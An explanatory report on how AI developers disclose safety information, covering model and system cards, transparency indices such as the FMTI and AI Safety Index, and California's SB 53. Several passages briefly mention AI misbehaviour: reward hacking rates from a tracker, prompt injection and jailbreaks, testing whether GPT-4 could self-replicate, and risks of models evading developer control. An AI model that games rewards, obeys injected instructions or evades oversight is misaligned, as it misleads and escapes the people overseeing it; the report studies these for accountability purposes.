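# What AI developers should disclose about safety policies, evaluations and red-teaming

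## Background: the documents in which AI developers report on safety

AI developers publish documents about what their models can do, how they tested them and which precautions they took. A model card accompanies a model and sets out its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer safety report that also covers the safeguards and product around the model. A safety framework is the developer's policy on which dangers it tests for, what level of danger triggers action and what that action is. An acceptable use policy states who may use a model and for what.

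Outside groups compare these disclosures using a transparency index, which scores each company on a fixed list of questions. For example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | With the model | Engineers choosing a model to build on; researchers comparing models |
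| System card | The developer | Usually at release, with updates for later versions | Customers, researchers, regulators and journalists looking for test results and safeguards |
| Safety framework | The developer | Ahead of the models it governs, with occasional revisions | Regulators and researchers checking whether a release followed the stated policy |
| Acceptable use policy | The developer | With the product, for as long as it is on offer | Customers who need to know what they may do |
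| Transparency index | An outside group, often academics | At intervals; the FMTI is annual | Policymakers, journalists, investors and business customers comparing companies |

Developers use the labels "model card" and "system card" loosely. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards and separate safety documents for developers, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose for its Copilot products. Many documents with "model card" in the title discuss the surrounding system, and the reverse also happens, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Documents with the same label can also differ in content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five large developers and found that xAI's concentrated on refusals and resistance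 to attack, Meta's gave prominence to environmental footprint, and OpenAI's had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation.

The documents also depend on one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Those labels come from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a reader judging the release needs the framework's rules as well as the card's results. The card also reports tests of whether the model's answers follow the company's Usage Policy. Index scorers rely on system cards too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* score sheet for GPT-4 awards a point for data curation based on one section of the model's system card.

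### The original model card and its limits

Model cards are older than the chatbots they now accompany. Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) and presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to a series of failures that were discovered only after companies had put their models to use. For instance, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and her collaborators later showed disproportionate errors for groups such as darker-skinned women.

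"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main requirement was that developers report performance separately for each relevant group, and for combinations such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly.

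Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The breakdown of results showed that when the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups (a higher false discovery rate). They concluded that the model might suit an application that picks out "fun moments" but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience. They also ruled out using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training pictures had judged appearance, not feeling. A second card, for a classifier of toxic comments, compared two versions. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release because results can change in this way between versions.

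All this suits a model with one task. A smile detector gives one of two answers, so a few error rates describe most of its failures, and its developer can list the sensible uses in advance. Nobody can list all the sensible uses of a general-purpose language model. Some of its worst hazards also come from things it does well. If a model gives correct and detailed help with a cyberattack, a table of error rates won't show it.

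The model card had other gaps. It describes a model, whereas many safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, are in the product around the model. It prompted developers to list risks and mitigations, but only under "ethical considerations", which *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) calls a vague concept at the end of the document. It also had no place for the decision to release. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that, before a card appeared, a careful review had already found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. Safety frameworks now cover how a company conducts that review and what result would make it hold a model back.

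Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and they recommended using cards alongside third-party audits and adversarial testing. They also hoped that people affected by a model's outputs would use cards to seek remedies, though *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better. The short card is still standard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads.

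### How system cards grew out of it

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot card that described a whole system, the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, rather than a single model. Meta reasoned that the same image classifier can help flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, so a description of the classifier alone leaves out most of what matters to a user. Meta wrote for ordinary users who wondered why they saw a given post, and did not discuss dangerous capabilities.

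OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It applied the wider scope of system cards to a general-purpose model, discussing use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model itself. It listed twelve areas of risk, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), weapons proliferation and cybersecurity. It also compared an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safety measures, with the version OpenAI launched. This gave outsiders some idea of how dangerous the model was without most of its safeguards and how much the safeguards changed. The card did not cover image capabilities or custom fine-tuning (further training by customers), and OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples.

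Cards have since become much more detailed. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, has separate entries for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), answers to users under 18, mental health, and deceptive behaviour towards users. Developers often publish only a supplement for minor versions. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety approach as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader has to consult all three documents to learn how GPT-5.2 is protected.

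A developer can also publish a card for a model it has not released to the general public. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos, which it gave only to cybersecurity firms, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos*. When anyone can download a model's weights, whoever runs a copy can leave out the developer's product-level safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate "safety card" for such models, covering which models each one derives from, how its developer trained it for safety, and its observed behaviour under realistic conditions.

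### From a test result to a release decision

The safety evaluations in system cards are planned tests of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and similar content, and measured how likely the model was to produce it. The results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. This effort is called elicitation, and too little of it can make a capable model look harmless.

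Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Red-teamers follow up whatever looks promising, so they can find problems that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, law and cybersecurity to probe GPT-4, and repeated the testing as it added protections.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk from a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, which covers a coding model, separates safeguards in the model from safeguards in the product. OpenAI trained the model to handle harmful tasks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. The product adds a sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment, and configurable limits on network access.

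Outside evaluation is testing or review by a party that is not part of the developer, whether or not the developer pays for it. In an early case, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September 2026 illustrates most of these terms. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), Astra scored perfectly on known vulnerabilities in a public test of writing exploits. It also found two previously unknown security flaws in an internal evaluation that OpenAI had built to keep the answers out of the training data. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That level is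 a risk threshold, meaning a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict release or stop. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks while it built and tested stronger protections, then opened the most advanced cybersecurity features only to vetted users.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the internal test, interpreted the result and made the decision. Outsiders can check each step only to the extent that the company documents it.

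### Disclosure, practice and safety

A transparency index measures how much a developer discloses, not how good its safety practices are or how safe its model is. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warns business readers that a system can perform well with little transparency, or poorly with a lot of it. The same caution applies to safety. One FMTI question is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the evaluation at release, and a company whose test was weak can truthfully answer yes.

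Mowshowitz, who reviews the major cards as they come out, gives examples of the gap. He describes Anthropic's cards as "giant doorstops", yet in his review *Claude Opus 5* he objected that the tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. In his view, this left Anthropic to rely on impressions. In *GPT 5.5*, he wrote that the tests in OpenAI's shorter card were thin and that he was not confident they would detect a new dangerous capability. He still thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, partly because of how people were reacting to it. These are one reader's opinions, and Anthropic or OpenAI might dispute them, but the length of the cards could not show who was right.

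Missing documents are just as hard to interpret. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, found no public card for several popular image and video generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine. It cautions against treating missing documentation as proof of missing safeguards. The companies may have good protections, but customers and regulators have no published card to check.

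Tests of the models themselves bear more directly on safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some results from a tracker run by the company Gray Swan. In tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result on prompt injection. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These figures cover particular hazards in staged scenarios, so they don't show whether a model is safe overall. Google's models rank near the bottom on reward hacking and at the top on prompt injection.

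### The case for disclosure, and two objections

The argument for disclosure is that developers hold most of the information about risks that largely fall on other people. Published results help customers choose a suitable model, let researchers look for flaws in the tests, and let regulators compare the results with later events. Wan and colleagues add that transparency supports corporate governance and competition. Developers object that disclosure can give away trade secrets. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this and did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques; where training data had to stay private, they asked for basic facts about its make-up. The other objection is that details help attackers. Meta warned with its first system card that too much information could let malicious actors reverse-engineer a system, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the transparency-security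 trade-off. Both objections are strong for details such as a working jailbreak or the recipe for a training run, but much weaker for the fact that a test took place, who ran it, which threshold applied and what the company decided. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 on the 2025 FMTI also suggests that a commercial developer can answer far more of these questions than most do.

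## How transparency indices score a developer

IBM's score of 95 means that the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) team judged that IBM had published enough on 95 of 100 questions. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT created the index to compare companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products run. They published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and the last of these was still the newest on the index's website in late July 2026.

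### What the questions cover

The 100 indicators fall into three domains:

- The 34 "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power, labour and money.
- The 30 "model" indicators concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks, its safeguards and the way the developer releases it.
- The 36 "downstream" indicators concern what happens after release: who uses the model, under what rules, and how the developer watches for problems.

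Each indicator is worth one point, so a company scores the same for reporting how much water it used in training as for naming the outside parties that tested its model for danger.

Every indicator has a name, a one-sentence question, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer. A developer earns the point for "Compute hardware for final training run" by disclosing both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to build the model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, answered that it had used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips and Google TPUs, about 1,500 processors in all, with roughly a 60:40 split between Nvidia and Google. Wan and colleagues considered this less precise than the company's 2024 answer, which had exact numbers for each chip, but the score stayed the same because the new answer still covered type and amount.

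Meta answered the same question by saying that pre-training had taken 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. This gives the type of chip and the total work done, but not the number of chips. The figure could mean a thousand chips running for 7,380 hours or ten thousand running for 738. Meta did not earn the point. Its only two points for computing came from naming its provider and reporting its carbon emissions.

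Several of the 2025 rules are stricter than the old ones. The earlier rule on capabilities accepted any clear description of several capabilities, and Wan and colleagues decided that a phrase as broad as "text generation" gave readers no useful information. A developer must now list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, it must publish the code and prompts.

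Other rules became easier to meet. Many questions about data now cover only the five largest sources, because companies had disclosed almost nothing when the team asked about all of them. A developer can also earn some points without disclosing the information itself, by explaining why it can't. If a cloud provider holds the energy figures, for example, the developer can say so and name the provider. The team generally also gives the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the obligation.

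### From 23 companies to 13 scores

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven agreed to write their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. The team wrote the reports for six others it considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published all 13 reports.

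The other ten companies have no score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Refusing to take part affected companies very differently. Microsoft does not appear in the ranking, while xAI, which also submitted no report, ranks last with 14 points.

Each score covers one flagship model, which the team and the company chose as of May 2025. OpenAI's was o3, Anthropic's was Claude 4 and Google's was Gemini 2.5. All three companies have since released newer flagships, and the scores don't cover the documentation for those.

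For the six reports it wrote, the team searched company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. It also built an AI agent that ran up to ten web searches per indicator, restricted to the company's own sites. The agent ran on Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, which was one of the six companies it was researching. It found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. It did well with material scattered over many web pages, such as usage policies, and less well with details deep inside technical documents. Team members checked everything it found because some passages looked relevant but weren't. No AI system proposed or set a published score.

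Missing thirteen indicators per company is a lot for a team that designed them. In 2023 the team compiled every report by hand. If it overlooked public information at a similar rate then, some companies scored low in the first edition because the team missed information they had published.

Two team members then scored each report independently. Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators required 1,300 decisions. Where they disagreed, they discussed the case and settled on a score with a written justification.

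Finally, the team sent each company its draft scores and allowed a week for a first response. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. The team made a few changes to keep its standards consistent across companies, but most were responses to what companies said.

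A gain of nearly ten points is large when the final average is about 41. Part of the gain comes from correcting oversights and part from new disclosure, which the team hopes to encourage. But a company with staff available to reply can score well above one that discloses the same amount and doesn't reply.

### How reliable the scoring is

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of decisions and disagreed on 138. That agreement rate is the highest of any edition, up from 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. But it overstates how reliable the scoring is, because most answers are "no" and two scorers who often say "no" will often agree by chance.

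Midjourney and xAI show how strong this effect can be. Each earned 14 points on the 100 indicators. Even if they earned those points on different indicators, both would score zero on the other 72, and so they would "agree" on 72% of the indicators.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that scorers achieved above chance with the most they could have achieved:

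kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two scorers each award a point in a share *p* of cases, they agree by chance in *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of them. In the final scores, *p* is about 0.41. But the scorers made their decisions before the companies responded, when the average score was 9.71 points lower, so *p* was probably closer to 0.31 for those decisions.

| Share of points awarded | Agreement expected by chance | Observed agreement | Kappa |
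|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 57% | 89.4% | 0.75 |
| 41% | 52% | 89.4% | 0.78 |

Kappa is fairer because it corrects for the agreement scorers would reach by chance, which is higher when one answer is much more common than the other. A value of 0.75 to 0.78 is still good, and means that the scorers achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. The figure is an estimate based on the assumptions that both scorers awarded points equally often and that the rate was the same for all 13 companies.

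The 138 disagreements come to about 11 per company. Some would have raised a company's total and others lowered it, so they partly cancel out. The scorers then resolved them through discussion. Google's two-point lead over Amazon is still weak evidence of a real difference. Both scorers also worked from the same report, so they could agree on a score while missing the same information.

### The 2025 scores

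The average score was 40.69. The table below gives each company's total, the change since 2024, and its points on the ten indicators that deal directly with a model's risks and mitigations (the index's term for safeguards).

| Company | Who wrote the report | Total out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Risk and mitigation points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | IBM | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | Writer | 72 | +16 | 4 |
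| AI21 Labs | AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | FMTI team | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | Google | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | FMTI team | 32 | First scored in 2025 | 2 |
| Meta | Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | FMTI team | 26 | First scored in 2025 | 0 |
| Mistral | FMTI team | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Midjourney | FMTI team | 14 | First scored in 2025 | 0 |
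| xAI | FMTI team | 14 | First scored in 2025 | 0 |

The December 2025 preprint is inconsistent on two of these totals, giving Anthropic both 46 and 43 and Meta both 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 produce the average of 40.69. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also reports that Meta fell by 29 points, which gives 31 given its 2024 score of 60. Anyone citing a company's total should check it against the website or the version Wan and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

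### What a total hides

Total scores can mislead readers who care about safety as to which developer is more open. Google scored 41 overall and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI earned 7 points on the ten risk and mitigation indicators and Google earned 3.

| Topic | Indicators | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 3 | 5 |
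| How the developer acquired its data | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Access to the model | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Release | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Everything else | 59 | 22 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 35 |

Google's lead comes mainly from training data, access and release, with a few points from other topics. A publisher worried about copyright might care most about those three areas, but they outweigh safety in the score only because they have more indicators.

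The choice of ten indicators can be disputed, since other parts of the index also bear on safety. Adding the seven indicators on monitoring after release, such as incident reporting, gives OpenAI 12 points out of 17 and Google 6. Adding the eight on release as well, one of which concerns risk thresholds, gives OpenAI 17 out of 25 and Google 13. OpenAI stays ahead in both cases, but its lead falls from six points to four when the release indicators are included.

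The same exercise also moves Writer from second place overall to sixth on risks and mitigations, behind OpenAI, whose total score is less than half of Writer's. Anyone who re-scores companies this way should choose the indicators before looking at the results, because with 100 available it is easy to find a set that favours almost any company.

### Which kinds of company score well

Wan and colleagues compared several groups of companies. With only 13 in the sample, one very unusual company, such as IBM, can create a gap between groups.

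US companies averaged 43 and the others 35.5, but without IBM the US average is 36.5. Companies that release their model's weights averaged 50, or 39 without IBM, and those that don't averaged 35. IBM also accounts for much of the 11-point lead of the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments for complying with the EU's AI law. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code affected how much companies disclosed, because it appeared midway through their work.

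The difference by type of customer is more robust. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, and still average 59 without IBM. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risk, and so has reason to ask for details that an ordinary chatbot user would not know how to use. However, all four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, so it is hard to separate the effect of their customers from the effect of taking part.

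Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the largest developers, belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

They argue more generally that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. Lawsuits over copyright and competition over computing power give every company reasons to keep quiet about how it builds models, yet IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM may have less to lose by revealing how it trained Granite than OpenAI would by revealing how it trained o3.

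### Has transparency declined?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced the latest result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Some companies have become less transparent, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates the decline.

The set of companies scored changed in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall figure. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, about 6 points less than in 2024. About two thirds of the drop in the overall figure therefore comes from scoring different companies.

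Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and 9 stayed the same. The team deliberately made several rules stricter, so a company could have published the same information as the year before and still lost points.

Of the 23 companies the team contacted, 7 (30%) wrote their own reports, down from 14 of 19 (74%) in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. A company can include unpublished information in its own report, whereas the team can only search for what is already public.

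Companies that refuse to report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators on which a company can earn a point only by releasing something publicly, such as the model's weights or a changelog. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that did not report do seem to disclose less, but the gap is much narrower than in the total scores, so some of the difference in totals must come from how the team gathered information.

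The score of 58 in 2024 also partly reflected the index's method. That year, companies could use their reports to disclose previously unpublished information, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators, according to Bommasani's *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). These disclosures did inform the public, but some were as simple as a company clarifying that it did not use human labour to create training data.

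The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta described which model behaviours it permitted and restricted. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no similar description elsewhere.

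These examples compare different models from one year to the next, so a change in score sometimes reflects a change in the product. Mistral lost a point because its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not. OpenAI, however, could have named its provider again.

The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, though on different questions. AI21 Labs rose by 41 points and Amazon by 27, while OpenAI fell by 13 and Meta by 23. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The scores support the claim that some leading developers now disclose less about their flagship models than they used to, but the averages do not show a decline across the industry.

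### The AI Safety Index: grades in place of a checklist

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, instead assesses how well companies manage safety, with disclosure as one part of that. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and is the fourth since November 2024.

The index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public material such as model cards, research papers and test results, and surveyed the companies on subjects they tend to say little about, such as whistleblower protection and outside evaluations.

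Seven experts then read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each domain, using absolute standards rather than a curve. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence and wrote a justification. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0, and kept the individual grades confidential.

Averaging reviewers' grades can hide their disagreements. Suppose a company runs excellent tests but allows no independent audit. One reviewer might give it a B for the tests and another a D for the missing audit. The average is a C, the same as if both had found the company mediocre.

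Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also in the top three. Anthropic came first in five of the six domains, including information sharing, and OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall, and Mistral came last. No company scored above a C− in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

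Both indices put Anthropic ahead of the other companies they both cover. They disagree more about DeepSeek, which scored one point above Meta on the FMTI but received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, where Meta came fourth. DeepSeek earned some of its FMTI points by describing its hardware and training time, which does little to reassure someone grading safety. The models and policies covered by the two editions are also more than a year apart, and Meta had published a fuller safety framework by the time of the second. IBM scored highest on the FMTI but is not in the AI Safety Index, so its transparency score can't be compared with a safety grade from the index's experts.

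### Comparing the two methods

The FMTI's scores are much easier to check. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* prints OpenAI's disclosures next to their scores. OpenAI scored 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data, where it cited its o3 system card, which lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. A reader who finds this harsh can compare OpenAI's wording with other companies' and argue for a different score. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can do the same with its grades, or calculate how far its seven reviewers agreed. A new panel might well reach different grades from the same evidence.

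The AI Safety Index's reviewers can consider whether a policy is any good. One FMTI indicator is whether a developer has a body that reviews important issues before deployment. A company could earn that point with a committee that its executives are free to ignore. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. A developer can also earn an FMTI point for publishing risk thresholds, but the AI Safety Index criticises several companies because their thresholds are too vague to measure.

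The same limit applies to test results. IBM answered the FMTI question on risk evaluation with scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories of harm. The point on this question does not depend on whether 0.81 is good enough for the leaking of personal information. The scores in the passage that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the index was assessing Granite 3.3.

However, judging quality brings in the reviewers' own values. They criticised Anthropic for its military work, for example. Readers will disagree about whether this belongs in a safety grade or is a separate political question, but they cannot remove its effect from the published average.

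A fixed list of questions is also easier to game. In 2025 the FMTI team gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator, and IBM followed the format of the examples in almost every answer, which surely helped its score. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the effort a company puts in. But they see the examples as an improvement because answers became more specific and easier to compare, and they intend the index to change what companies do as well as measure it. This defence works when a company can only earn the point by publishing something of substance, as IBM did when it disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, but less well when a company can earn the point by explaining that someone else has the figures. The stricter rules of 2025 are the team's main remedy for points that companies had earned with empty answers.

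Discretionary weights make the AI Safety Index harder to game, since a company can't know in advance what will impress a reviewer. But the institute publishes a list of ways each company could raise its future grade "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as restoring a promise to pause development, would take real change, while others, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, could be mostly paperwork.

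Both indices have conflicts of interest, and Wan and colleagues describe theirs in detail. Kevin Klyman, one of the project's leaders, took a job at Google in October 2025. They state that all scores were final before then, that he had no further involvement, and that Rishi Bommasani, another leader, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Their timeline is less exact and places the final scoring between September and December. Bommasani helped to write the EU Code of Practice, whose signatories the paper compares with other companies. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues say that these ties did not affect the results. Outsiders can partly test that claim by re-scoring IBM's answers.

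The Future of Life Institute has a different potential bias, because it campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of the same cause. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published with the grades. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, who directs a government-linked safety institute in Beijing, and three of the graded companies are Chinese. This doesn't show that the grades are wrong, and people who have studied these dangers for years are the obvious choice to judge a safety plan. But because the individual grades are confidential, a reader can't check whether one harsh or lenient reviewer changed a company's result.

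## What the law requires developers to publish

Participation in the 2025 FMTI was voluntary, and Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined, but governments can compel developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required documentation from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one. The United States has no federal equivalent.

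Much of what these laws require never reaches the public. Some information goes to a government office that keeps it confidential, and the laws encourage some other disclosures without requiring them. A reader who finds a gap in a system card therefore needs to know whether the developer broke a rule, told a regulator instead, or had no duty to disclose.

### Who has to comply with SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 for further training would therefore exceed the threshold.

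The fuller duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very powerful model but less revenue has only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

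The safety duties concern only "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
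- a model evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not require developers to publish anything about bias, privacy or how their chatbots respond to suicidal users. The definition also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

### What California makes public

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

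- using national, international and industry standards
- setting risk thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
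- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

The developer chooses what to write under each heading. For example, it must set risk thresholds, but officials don't check whether they are low enough to be useful. It must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework, even to weaken it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

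The other public document is the statutory transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This information would fit on half a page. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a fuller model card that also included performance figures.

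Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They may put this in a system card, so a company that already publishes one may not need a separate document.

Because SB 53 requires "summaries", developers have a lot of discretion over what to publish. The law does not require them to publish test prompts, raw scores or an account of how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Nor does it cover training data, computing power or labour, the subjects of the FMTI's 34 upstream indicators. It encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice.

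Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The description helps readers see that something is missing, but a developer writing a summary can often leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything.

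SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban covers voluntary statements, such as a claim about catastrophic risk in a company blog post, as well as the required documents.

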